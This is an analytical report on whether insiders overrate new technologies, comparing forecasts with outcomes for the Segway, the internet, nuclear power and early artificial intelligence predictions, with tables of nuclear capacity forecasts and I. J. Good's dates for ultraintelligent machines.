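# Past technology hype as evidence on whether insiders overrate their own technology

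## Hype, insiders and overconfidence: what is being asked

People who build or sell a new technology often predict that it will change how most people live, or even the course of history. Some of these predictions came true, and many did not. Engineers, executives and investors are now making similar predictions about artificial intelligence (AI), and governments, savers and students have to decide how far to believe them. One way to decide is to compare what insiders said about earlier technologies with what happened next.

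In December 2001 the American inventor Dean Kamen unveiled the Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle that moves when its rider leans. Kamen told Time magazine that it "will be to the car what the car was to the horse and buggy". John Doerr, a venture capitalist with money in the company, had said it might be bigger than the internet, and he predicted that the firm would reach $1 billion in sales faster than any other in history. Production ended in July 2020. *The Segway rolls into the sunset* (Morris, 2020) puts total sales at only 140,000 machines and the launch price at $5,000. At that price, sales came to about $700 million in more than eighteen years, though more expensive models for institutions would raise the figure somewhat.

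Six years before the Segway, Doerr had said much the same about the internet. His firm was an early investor in Netscape, which made a popular web browser. After Netscape's shares soared in 1995, he told the San Francisco Chronicle that the internet might be "under-hyped" and would possibly matter more than network television (quoted in Elon University's database of predictions). He was right about the internet's importance, and he held to his view even when internet companies were failing. In the Los Angeles Times' *He Who Lured Net Firms With Talk of Wealth Regrets He Did* (2000), he took back only his line about the "largest legal creation of wealth in history", though he still expected it to come true.

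The same man, in the same job and with a stake in both products, was right about the internet and badly wrong about the Segway. A reader who discounted everything he said because he was an investor would have avoided his mistake about the Segway but also dismissed his correct forecast about the internet. Outsiders could be wrong too. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. In *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, Ridley quotes this forecast as a warning to sceptics.

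This section examines the argument that insiders' claims that AI is decisive deserve a discount, because people close to earlier technologies often said the same and were often wrong. Tom Standage gives a short version in his 1998 history of the telegraph, *The Victorian Internet*, writing that people once took the telegraph for a cure-all and that we are "still making the same mistake today" (quoted in Goldman's *The Victorian Internet*, 2007). Roelof Botha, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, makes such a claim about AI in Axios' *"Bubble" misses AI's capacity for change, investors say* (2025). He recalls the dot-com era, mobile phones and cloud computing and says that AI "surpasses all of them and more". How much to discount his claim depends on who made the failed claims of the past and exactly what they claimed.

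### Who counts as an insider

In this report, an insider is anyone who builds, funds, sells or invests in a technology. Insiders differ considerably in their knowledge and motives. A builder does the research or the engineering. A promoter is an insider whose job or money depends on other people believing in the technology, such as a chief executive or the head of a government agency with a budget to defend. Investors are promoters too. They have put money into the technology, which suggests that they believe in it, but they also gain when later investors come to share their optimism. One person can be both builder and promoter, as Kamen was, while Doerr was only a promoter.

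Later accounts blur these roles. Morris attributes the billion-dollar forecast to Kamen, while Time, at the launch, attributed it to Doerr. Time is probably the better witness, since its reporter had spent three months with Kamen's team. If so, one of the best-known misjudgements about the Segway belongs to the financier, and anyone who files it under "engineers overrate their own inventions" has put it in the wrong column. (Kamen made enough bold forecasts of his own.)

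An outsider has no working or financial tie to the technology. Outsiders include experts in nearby fields, who often know enough to judge a claim and have less reason to want it true. Andy Grove, the chairman of the chipmaker Intel, was an outsider to the Segway. He tried it and called it gorgeous, but when Time asked about the business he answered that "the consumer market is always harder". Jeff Bezos of Amazon had similar doubts, and pointed out that walking already works very well. He was less clearly an outsider, because Amazon was among the first customers and Doerr had backed Amazon. Both men were right about consumers but expected a great deal from corporate buyers, a market Grove called "almost unlimited". They judged the Segway's prospects better than the insiders did, but total sales of 140,000 suggest they were still too hopeful about corporate demand.

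Public statements are also an imperfect record of what people thought. The press quoted Steve Jobs of Apple as saying that the Segway was as big a deal as the personal computer. *Behind the scenes* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2008) recounts a private preview at which Jobs said of the design, "I think it sucks!", and complained that the machine's shape was neither innovative nor elegant. The two remarks don't strictly conflict, since someone can dislike a product's looks and still expect it to sell, but the public heard only the praise.

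Insiders also disagree with one another. George Hotz, who blogs as geohot, has built AI products since 2014. In *I love LLMs, I hate hype* (geohot, 2026), he says he is giddy about language models and self-driving cars, but he offers to bet everything he has that AI won't suddenly change everything one day. He expects AI to create a lot of value and doubts that the leading labs will capture it. Botha and Hotz are both insiders, so anyone who discounts what insiders say has to specify which insiders they mean.

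### Over-optimism and overconfidence

People confuse over-optimism with overconfidence. Over-optimism means expecting more than happens, or expecting it sooner, while overconfidence means being surer than one's record warrants.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten predictions an 80% chance of coming true. About eight should come true, but only four do. The forecaster is overconfident. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because someone whose 80% predictions come true 80% of the time would get four or fewer out of ten only about six times in a thousand, provided the predictions are independent.

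Whether this forecaster was also over-optimistic depends on what the predictions were about. If each prediction was "this product will be on sale within five years", the forecaster expected eight products and got four, which is over-optimism. If each was instead that a product would *not* be on sale within five years, the forecaster expected two products and got six, which is just as overconfident but too pessimistic. Krugman's sentence about the fax machine was also too pessimistic. An engineer who says "probably five years, though twenty wouldn't surprise me", and then sees the technology arrive in twelve, was over-optimistic about the date but not obviously overconfident, because twelve years fell within the stated range.

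The proviso about independence matters for history because forecasts about a single technology tend to fail together. When Segways didn't sell, the forecasts of revenue, factory output and car-free city centres all failed for the same reason, so ten failed forecasts about one product are closer to one observation than to ten. One miss is also weak evidence of overconfidence, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% predictions fail one time in five. Most claims that a technology will define an era can't be scored this way because they come without a number. Doerr, for example, said "maybe" about the Segway and "possibly" about the internet.

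### Four claims in one

A claim that a technology will define an era usually combines four simpler claims about whether it can work at all (possibility), when it will arrive (timing), how many people will use it or how much money it will make (scale), and where it will stand among the technologies that changed history (rank). The first claim can be true when the other three are false, as happened with the Segway.

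The machine had cost more than $100 million to develop, and it worked. Its gyroscopes and ten microprocessors kept riders upright, including Grove when Doerr pushed him in the chest. An official at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission compared its safety features to those of medical devices.

On timing, Kamen told Time that he would stake his reputation, money and time on the Segway becoming "the way many people in many places get around" within ten years. Electrek (2020) reports that the company promised to sell over 100,000 in the first year and took well over a decade to do it. On scale, the company built a factory meant to produce 40,000 machines a month by the end of 2002. At that rate, it could have made every machine the company ever sold in three and a half months. On rank, Kamen said that ending up with "a few billion-dollar niche markets" would be a disappointment, and the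 Segway ended up with tour groups, private security guards and the police.

Morris gives three reasons for the failure, and none is an engineering failure. The vehicle cost as much as a decent used car, it looked intimidating next to a bicycle, and the company's president thought it had been too durable, so owners had no need to buy a second one. Builders know more than anyone about whether a thing can work, but it's much less clear that they know more than a retailer or a city planner about how many people will want one. Scale and rank depend mostly on that demand.

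A forecast can also be wrong about timing but right about rank. Ridley points out that inventors had perfected the light bulb, the dynamo, the turbine and the electric motor by 1885, yet electricity began to transform factories only in the early decades of the twentieth century. Someone who promised electric factories everywhere by 1895 would have been wrong about the date but right about the importance, so it would be a mistake to record that person simply as "wrong". Rank also takes the longest of the four to judge. Sales figures come out every quarter, but a technology's place in history may take fifty years to become clear, and even then historians can disagree.

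### Amara's law

There are two popular accounts of how expectations about a technology go wrong over time. One is the hype cycle, a model from the consultancy Gartner in which expectations peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover as the technology settles into steady use. Researchers can test whether real technologies follow that path. The other, Amara's law, is the older, looser claim that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

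Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, an American think tank. Nobody seems to know when he first stated the law that bears his name. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates it to 1978 without giving a source. Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984, told Ridley that the first instance is probably in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. Saffo added that Amara thought of it as an observation rather than a law, and that someone else named it after him. The wording is also uncertain. *Amara's law* (Atkins, 2001) passes on a 2001 email in which a member of the institute wrote that colleagues there disagreed about it. The idea may not have been new. Futility Closet also quotes a 1965 line by the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider, who was already citing as a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done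 in five or ten.

Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) traces the pattern to two separate errors. Excited people lose sight of the mundane reasons why a new technology has little effect at first, and they overlook how its consequences compound later. Both errors seem plausible. If the law held in general, it would change the argument from past hype considerably, because past hype would then be a reason to doubt claims about timing but to revise claims about long-run importance upward.

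Amara's law can't hold in general. Enthusiasts overestimated the Segway in both the short run and the long run. Ridley's historical examples are steam locomotives, electricity and the internet, all of which succeeded. People looking for examples of the law will tend to find successful technologies, because few ask whether they once underestimated something that has since disappeared.

Amara's law also sets no dates. Ridley suggests that expectations are about right after fifteen years, but that is his own estimate. Without a fixed horizon, a promoter can answer any missed deadline by asking for more time. Someone could even defend the Segway this way, but only by taking "the technology" to mean small electric vehicles in general. Morris reports the company's statement that its products make up 70% of the world's shared electric scooters, so perhaps such vehicles did arrive in cities, late,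 much as Amara would have expected. Kamen's forecasts, however, were about the particular self-balancing machine he was selling.

### Chronocentrism

Chronocentrism is the egotism of thinking that one's own generation stands on the cusp of history, a definition the Jerusalem Post takes from Standage. If people are prone to this, they will overrate whatever technology is new in their lifetime, whether or not they have money in it.

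Standage's main example is the electric telegraph. The New Atlantis repeats some of the declarations he collected, including one observer's view that the telegraph was "removing causes of misunderstanding, and promoting peace and harmony throughout the world". A century and a half later Nicholas Negroponte, a prominent promoter of digital technology, predicted that the internet would end nationalism and bring about world peace. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, agreed in a mailing-list message (Cerf 2018, *Early Internet history*) that if one replaces "telegraph" with "internet", the telegraph's history contains the same hype as the years 1995 to 2000, especially once the cables crossed the Atlantic.

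The forecasts of peace were wrong both times, but they concerned only one effect of the telegraph, and their failure doesn't make it unimportant. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Review of 'The Victorian Internet'*, Standage argues that the telegraph changed society more than the internet has. His best example of hype is therefore also, by his account, a very important technology. He mainly criticises internet enthusiasts for thinking that nothing like it had happened before, which is compatible with the internet being very important. Scepticism was no more reliable a signal than enthusiasm, and the telegraph met with both, according to an essay in The Independent drawn from the book.

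Chronocentrism can explain why someone would believe that a technology defines their era even if it doesn't. It can't show that the belief is false, since some generations did live through the arrival of electricity or the railways, and people who called those technologies era-defining at the time were right. Botha's comparison could be chronocentric, because the three earlier waves he ranks below AI all fall within his own career, but deciding whether he is wrong requires evidence about AI itself.

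## Nuclear power: forecasts from the 1950s to the 1970s and what was built

Nuclear power is a better test of what insiders know than the Segway, which was one product from one firm. Agencies and companies forecast the growth of nuclear power for decades, often with numbers and dates. A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms (fission) and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine. A large reactor can deliver about one gigawatt of electricity (a million kilowatts), so a forecast in gigawatts is roughly a count of large reactors.

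Before anyone had discovered fission, physicists disagreed about whether atoms could supply power. Bodansky (2004), in *Nuclear Power Development*, recounts that Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reportedly dismissed the hope as "moonshine". In 1934 Leo Szilard, who later helped instigate the American atomic bomb programme, doubted that coal mining and oil production could survive more than a couple of years if his planned experiments worked. Szilard overestimated the scale of atomic power, but reactors soon proved Rutherford wrong about whether it was possible. The first ran in Chicago in December 1942 at 200 watts, and by September 1944 one at Hanford, in Washington State, was producing a million times as much heat. From then on people argued about how soon nuclear power would arrive, how much it would supply and how it would rank among energy sources.

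In the first official forecast, a 1945 government report on the bomb project, Henry Smyth wrote that most of those consulted expected a nuclear industry to grow slowly over many years, with a good chance of power "for special purposes" within ten years. The US Navy was testing submarine reactors by 1953. Business Week was more optimistic in 1947, putting commercial atomic electricity about five years away and reporting that respected scientists privately expected almost all power stations to be atomic within twenty years. The first American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up at the end of 1957, and in 1970 reactors supplied only about 1.4% of the country's electricity.

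### "Too cheap to meter"

In a speech to science writers on 16 September 1954, Lewis Strauss predicted that the next generation would have electricity at home that was "too cheap to meter". Strauss was chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the US agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In the same passage he predicted fast and safe travel, much longer lives, and an end to famines.

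Defenders of the industry have since argued that Strauss meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, on which the AEC had a secret programme. Bodansky, citing Strauss's son, thinks there is a good chance he did. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers, as he reports in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. The staff suggestions for the speech were about fission. A few days after the speech, when radio reporters asked about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, Strauss repeated the phrase and said the day might be close at hand. In August 1955 he called fusion a very long-range prospect. Wellock's evidence is stronger than the son's later recollection because it dates from the time.

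Strauss presented the forecast as a personal one. He told the writers that a government agency "ought not to indulge in predictions", but that as a private person he felt free to make some. His own agency had been much more cautious in testimony to Congress that June, saying it hoped nuclear electricity would cost about the same as conventional electricity "within a decade or two". That forecast was fairly accurate, since Bodansky reports that nuclear power was cheaper than fossil fuels in the United States for a period in the 1970s.

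The power companies, which would have to buy the reactors, disliked the slogan. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill, and the trade journal Electrical World called it a "delusion". James Ramey, a former AEC commissioner, later said that nobody had taken the statement very seriously. But William Laurence, a prize-winning science reporter at the New York Times, did. He publicised the phrase and wrote that within a decade nuclear fuel would probably be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete. The most famous failed promise of the nuclear age came from an agency head, and an outsider helped spread it while much of the industry objected.

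### Sceptics among the builders

Some builders had already warned against such promises. *Atomic Myths, Radioactive Realities* (Makhijani, 2004) quotes C. G. Suits, research director of General Electric, which later became one of the two largest reactor manufacturers. Suits said in 1951 that people in some of the laboratories working on atomic power would laugh aloud at the idea that it would free mankind from toil. He called it "expensive power, not cheap power as the public has been led to believe", and expected it to stay unattractive for a long time.

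Makhijani, a critic of nuclear power, calculates that even if nuclear fuel had been free, households would still have paid about 85% as much for electricity, because most of the cost came from generating equipment and the distribution network. He says that several government and company studies before 1954 had found that nuclear power would not be cheap, and he treats Strauss's optimism as part of a propaganda effort. But Strauss may have believed what he said, and he labeled it as a personal view.

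In June 1953 Hyman Rickover, the admiral who led the Navy's reactor programme, wrote a memorandum comparing "academic" reactors with practical ones. He described an academic reactor as simple, small, cheap and quick to build, and said nobody was building it yet. A practical reactor was under construction, behind schedule, very expensive and complicated, and it needed an immense amount of development on apparently trivial items. Rickover gave this warning about cost and time a decade before American utilities began to order reactors in large numbers. The historian Daniel Pope, in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, describes him as one of the technology's most enthusiastic proponents.

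Strauss, Suits and Rickover fit what the sociologist Donald MacKenzie calls the certainty trough, in which a technology's committed sponsors doubt it less than its makers do. Other builders fit it less well. Alvin Weinberg, a reactor designer who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was fervent about nuclear power's place in history, and said in 1981 that he had once had a little of the spirit of Iran's Ayatollah Khomeini. Yet long before the accident at Three Mile Island, he worried about how the industry sited, designed and managed its reactors, according to the introduction to his essay *Nuclear Energy*.

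Advocates had motives besides money for overselling nuclear power. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1963 that they had gone too far because they were determined to prove that the atom had a peaceful use. He had come to doubt parts of the programme, and told a hearing that he "would not dream of living in the borough of Queens" if New York's utility built a reactor there.

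### The rush of orders

Official aims were still modest in the early 1960s. The AEC's 1962 report to President Kennedy, *Civilian Nuclear Power*, said reactors were close to competing where other fuel was expensive, with 1968 as the target date. Utilities had ordered only 14 reactors between 1953 and 1960, most of them small.

General Electric changed the market in December 1963, when it agreed to build a 650-megawatt station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, the company planned to absorb any overruns and lose money on the early plants so that it would lead the market if demand took off. Westinghouse made similar offers. Utilities then ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967, which made up nearly half the generating capacity they bought in those years. Glenn Seaborg, a Nobel-winning chemist who discovered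 plutonium and chaired the AEC through the 1960s, told the radio network NER that the rising orders were evidence of real accomplishment.

The orders were weaker evidence than they looked. Manufacturers based their prices on how much they were willing to lose, so the prices gave little information about what a reactor cost to build. No one had experience running reactors as large as those on offer, either. The typical order grew from 500 to 800 megawatts when the largest plant in service produced 200. Some insiders noticed these weaknesses. A 1967 article from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) pointed out that no second-generation water reactor had begun routine operation, and that no buyer would soon see Oyster Creek's price again.

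Forecasters raised their estimates of nuclear capacity as utilities ordered more reactors. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, by Goodman and Krymm, lists successive forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980. The forecast rose from 40 gigawatts in 1962 to 75 in 1964, 95 in 1966 and 150 in 1970, then fell to about 102 in 1974. Actual capacity in 1980 was a little over 50 gigawatts, judging by how much electricity American reactors generated that year and how hard they were running. The 1962 forecast, made eighteen years ahead, was slightly too low, while the 1970 forecast, only ten years ahead, was almost three times the actual figure. The later forecasts were less accurate because much of the newer information behind them consisted of orders that utilities went on to cancel.

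### Forecasts for the year 2000

Later writers credit Seaborg with predicting in 1971 that reactors would supply nearly all the world's electricity by 2000. *Energy at the Crossroads* (Smil, 2006) gives a milder version, that fission would "dominate" world generation. *The Plutonium Economy of the Future*, Seaborg's October 1970 speech to plutonium specialists, is milder still and covers only the United States. It describes 1,100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity supplying 70% of American electricity in 2000. Seaborg called his numbers "illustrations and not predictions".

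That caveat deserves some credit, but Seaborg immediately weakened it by adding that most past predictions of energy use had turned out too low. Later in the speech he said that reasonable changes in his assumptions would move the nuclear total for 2000 by no more than about 20% either way. The actual total was 91% below his forecast, so he was over-optimistic about scale and overconfident about his range. He was also both a builder and a promoter, and plutonium, the element he had discovered, was central to his forecast. He expected two-thirds of the capacity to come from breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume. Congress stopped funding the American breeder project in 1983, and other countries have largely abandoned the design.

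The best-known official forecast is 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in the United States by 2000, about twelve times the 98 gigawatts the country had that year. Bodansky traces it to the "most likely" case in *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972), a report by the Atomic Energy Commission's Forecasting Branch. Smil dates it to 1974 and may have been thinking of a successor report, *Nuclear power growth, 1974-2000* (1974). Some later accounts attribute the forecast to the Department of Energy, which did not exist until 1977.

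Official forecasters then lowered their estimates slowly. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the AEC's successor agency cut the low estimate for 2000 from 850 to 625 gigawatts in 1975. In 1979 the GAO, the auditing office of Congress, put the government's forecast from before Three Mile Island at 340 gigawatts. World forecasts were wrong by a similar factor.

| Forecast for 2000 | Made in | Gigawatts | Reported by |
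|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Seaborg's illustration | 1970 | 1,100 | Seaborg |
| United States, AEC "most likely" | 1972 | 1,200 | Bodansky |
| United States, AEC range | 1974 | 850–1,400 | Goodman and Krymm |
| United States, successor agency's low case | 1975 | 625 | Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| United States, pre-accident expectations | 1979 | 340 | GAO |
| **United States, actual** | | **98** | Bodansky |
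| World, AEC range | 1974 | 2,450–3,950 | Goodman and Krymm |
| World, IAEA "most likely" | 1974–75 | 3,600 | Goodman and Krymm |
| **World, actual (2003)** | | **360** | Bodansky |

Goodman and Krymm acknowledged that expectations for nuclear power had become "a function of the optimism of the forecaster" and of the date. They still published 3,600 gigawatts as their reference case, and said this figure would barely change if fossil fuel prices fell by a third.

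Forecasters without a stake in reactors also expected far too much of nuclear power, though less than Westinghouse, which sold reactors. *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Electricity Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977) collected forecasts, most of them from 1973 to 1975, of the heat that American reactors would supply in 2000. The actual figure was about 8 quads (quadrillion British thermal units). Westinghouse had the highest forecast, 94 quads, and the physicist Edward Teller expected 60. The Environmental Protection Agency, which had no reactors to sell, expected 45, and the White House's Council on Environmental Quality expected 35.

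The closest number came from the Ford Foundation, a charity, which published three scenarios. Reactors would supply 43 quads if energy use kept growing as before, 11 under a drive for national self-sufficiency, and 3 under a programme of energy saving. The foundation was describing choices, so it deserves only partial credit for the scenario that came close. But it treated demand as something that could change, whereas most forecasters, insiders and outsiders alike, extrapolated the same rising trend. Financial interest probably explains part of the gap between Westinghouse's forecast and those of the environmental agencies, but not why the agencies' own forecasts were four to six times too high.

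### Where the error came from

In his speech, Seaborg gave figures for both total electricity and the nuclear share, so the error in his forecast can be roughly divided between the two. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.

| | Seaborg for 2000 | Actual in 2002 | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US electricity | 10,000 terawatt-hours | about 3,900 | 2.6 |
| Nuclear share | 70% | 20% | 3.5 |
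| Nuclear electricity | just under 7,000 terawatt-hours | 780 | 9 |

The factors for demand and share multiply to give the factor of nine. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, weak demand accounts for a little over two-fifths of the shortfall and the low nuclear share for the rest. Capacity fell short by a factor of eleven, more than output did, because reactors eventually ran better than Seaborg had assumed. His numbers imply that they would produce about 73% of their theoretical maximum, but American reactors averaged 90% in 2002.

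Forecasters overestimated electricity demand for reasons that had little to do with reactors. Electricity use grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 but by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984). Most utilities had extended the earlier trend without allowing for prices or the state of the economy. When the price of oil quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, forecasters could reasonably expect nuclear power to benefit, and Goodman and Krymm calculated that it should. But the same shock brought on a recession and a push to save energy, and utilities found that they had ordered far too many power stations of every kind. They cancelled coal plants too, though less than half as many as nuclear ones.

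Cost explains much of that difference. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, after adjusting for inflation, reactors due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those completed in 1971, while coal plants became about three times as expensive. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, excluding interest, an average of about three times the utilities' first estimates. Pope gives an extreme case from the Pacific Northwest, where a group of public utilities started five reactors and finished one, seven years late and at about eight times the original estimate.

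The effect of delay is harder to separate from that of cost. Between 1967 and 1974 the time needed to build a reactor grew from 5.5 years to 8.5, while coal plants still took about five. But reactors that were finished late still count towards the total for 2000 if they were running by then, and only three American reactors, totalling about 3.6 gigawatts, were still unfinished that year. Delay did its harm by raising costs. Invention & Technology estimates that interest and inflation made up almost half the average $730 million cost of a reactor ordered in 1974.

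Overruns and cancellations leave most of the gap unexplained. American utilities ordered 246 gigawatts of reactors in all and had cancelled about 110 by 1984. If they had finished every one, the country would still have had only about a fifth of the 1,200 gigawatts the AEC forecast. Nearly nine-tenths of the shortfall consists of reactors that utilities never ordered.

### Was it regulation?

Supporters of nuclear power often say the forecasts were reasonable but regulators and protesters kept them from coming true. They have some good evidence. One firm counted 145 new federal regulations in the 1970s, and the rules often forced builders to alter reactors already under construction. On Long Island, state and local opposition kept the completed Shoreham reactor from ever running at full power. The main safety worry of the period was whether emergency cooling systems would work in large reactors,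 and they performed better than expected when engineers finally tested them in 1978.

Yet the rules resulted partly from the industry's own haste. Manufacturers were selling reactors several times larger than any in service, and in 1969 the AEC had only three people evaluating the emergency cooling designs. Pope says most studies have found that safety and security concerns largely justify the cost of regulation.

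The order of events also counts against the simple form of the defence. Reactor orders collapsed before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, though many people date the collapse from that accident. Utilities ordered 129 reactors from 1971 to 1974 but only 13 from 1975 to 1978, and they later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Costs had also exceeded estimates before the accident. Reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice what utilities had predicted, according to the Congressional Budget Office, and most of them were running well before 1979.

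The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* describes 1974 as a year of contrasts. Regulators had cleared their backlog and issued 13 operating licences in ten months, but utilities were finding loans harder to get and beginning to doubt that demand would keep growing. The industry had already lost most of its customers by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The accident made things much worse, and the projected building time reached 12 years in 1980.

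France is the best evidence in the forecasters' defence. It had little fossil fuel and a strong tradition of central planning, and it settled on a standard design and a single national utility. By 2002 reactors supplied 78% of its electricity, more than the 70% Seaborg had imagined for the United States. His share was therefore achievable with ordinary reactors instead of his breeders. There is less agreement about what the French programme cost and how those costs changed over time. Koomey's *Our journal article critiquing a recent Energy Policy article on nuclear costs* describes one round of a dispute over how to interpret reactor costs around the world.

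To match the French share and supply 78% of the electricity Americans used in 2002, the United States would have needed about 390 gigawatts of reactors running as well as American ones did, or about 460 running like the French ones. That is four or five times what it had, so politics and industrial organisation could have made a large difference. Even with French institutions, though, the AEC's forecast of 1,200 gigawatts would have been between two and a half and three times too high, because Americans didn't use enough electricity to need that much capacity.

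In 1993 the world's reactors generated more electricity than all the world's power stations had in 1959, according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 3*. By the early 2000s they supplied about a sixth of the world's electricity. An accurate forecast in 1954 would have described a major new industry, but not one that changed how most people live.

### The targets of 2025

Governments are again setting ambitious goals. In May 2025 President Trump signed orders meant to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, with ten large reactors under construction by 2030. More than thirty countries have endorsed a pledge to triple world capacity by 2050, to roughly 1,100 gigawatts. That is less than a third of what the IAEA once thought most likely for 2000.

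Missing a target is weaker evidence of bad judgement than missing a forecast, because a target is an intention. Past building rates give some idea of how hard these targets will be to meet. Adding 300 gigawatts in 25 years means adding 12 a year. During its great expansion, from the end of 1974 to 1990, the United States added a little over 4 a year. Between 1997 and 2024 it completed three reactors, totalling about 3.4 gigawatts, and it had no large power reactor under construction when Trump signed the orders. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted in 2025 that the last "nuclear renaissance", some two decades earlier, had produced few orders, "all of which went badly wrong".

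## Artificial intelligence from 1956 to the early 1990s

In early artificial intelligence, the people building the technology made the boldest forecasts. This differs from nuclear power, where Lewis Strauss, the head of a government agency, promised electricity too cheap to meter, while several reactor builders were more cautious.

The field got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The organisers wrote in their proposal that ten men could make "a significant advance" in two months on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) tries to read the proposal without hindsight and finds it careful. The four organisers included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester,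 who designed IBM's 701 computer, so they had direct experience of what computers could do. Machines were already doing calculations that had once required exceptional people, and nobody had good reason to think that parsing an English sentence would be much harder.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the plan would have looked like the most reliable estimate of its day, although it turned out to be wildly wrong. They fault its lack of humility. The 701 had about nine kilobytes of memory, so anyone who expected machines with so little memory to think was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

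### What the founders forecast

Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, traced many early forecasts to their original sources. He placed the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but also found that later writers often exaggerate the best-known examples.

Herbert Simon supplied several of those examples. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) prints a talk he gave on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. *The Optimists*, an online history, lists two more forecasts with the same deadline, that a computer would prove an important new theorem and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None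 of the four came true in time. IBM's Deep Blue did beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but in 1997, forty years after Simon's talk (Senator, 2026, *Implications for AI Research*).

At least one person doubted the chess forecast from the start. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who recalled reading about the chess program behind the forecast and laughing, "because I knew too much about chess". Hindsight may have sharpened that memory, but a chess player could plausibly judge how far the program was from a world title better than its programmers could.

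In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing "any work that a man can do". Writers often quote this sentence without its context, a passage about comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker or machine should do the work where its advantage over others is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon was forecasting human-level AI.

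The passage supports that reading less than it seems to. Suppose a machine can do ten hours of a clerk's work in an hour but only two hours of a gardener's. The machine is better at both jobs, but while machines are scarce it makes sense to give them the clerical work and leave the garden to people. Comparative advantage therefore limits only what Simon expected to happen to jobs, not what he expected machines to be able to do. Other remarks he made in 1960, quoted by the historian Thomas Haigh in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, also favour the stronger reading. Simon predicted that machines could take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years", and that they could duplicate the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information in about a decade. The context makes his claim about scale more moderate, but he was still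 far too early.

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, was vaguer about dates. In 1961, when he was 33, he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline for that forecast fell in the 1990s. The 1961 forecast is much harder to fault, partly because he wrote only that machines "may" surpass us.

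The mathematician I. J. Good gave actual dates, and he kept revising them. Muehlhauser collected four versions.

| Year | Good's forecast | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1972–1989 |
| 1962 | A machine able to design better machines, setting off an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probably than not, within the century | by 2000 |
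| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years | 1984–2004 |

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, a higher bar than human-level AI. In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, he pushed his central date back by sixteen years. He deserves credit for publishing ranges, and in 1959 he allowed that such a machine might not arrive within a century. But even the latest dates in both ranges were too early, so he was overconfident as well as over-optimistic.

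### The Life magazine quotation

The most extreme forecast from this period comes from a quotation that may have been invented. In November 1970 Life magazine published Brad Darrach's article about Shakey, a mobile robot in California. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in "three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", and that it would reach genius level within months.

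As soon as Minsky saw this quotation in print, he denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. He later called it "made up". Bert Raphael, a Shakey researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that Darrach described seeing the robot do things nobody had shown him. The article also misspells the robot's name and gives Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". Darrach imagined Shakey exploring the moon alone for months, but according to one historian the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

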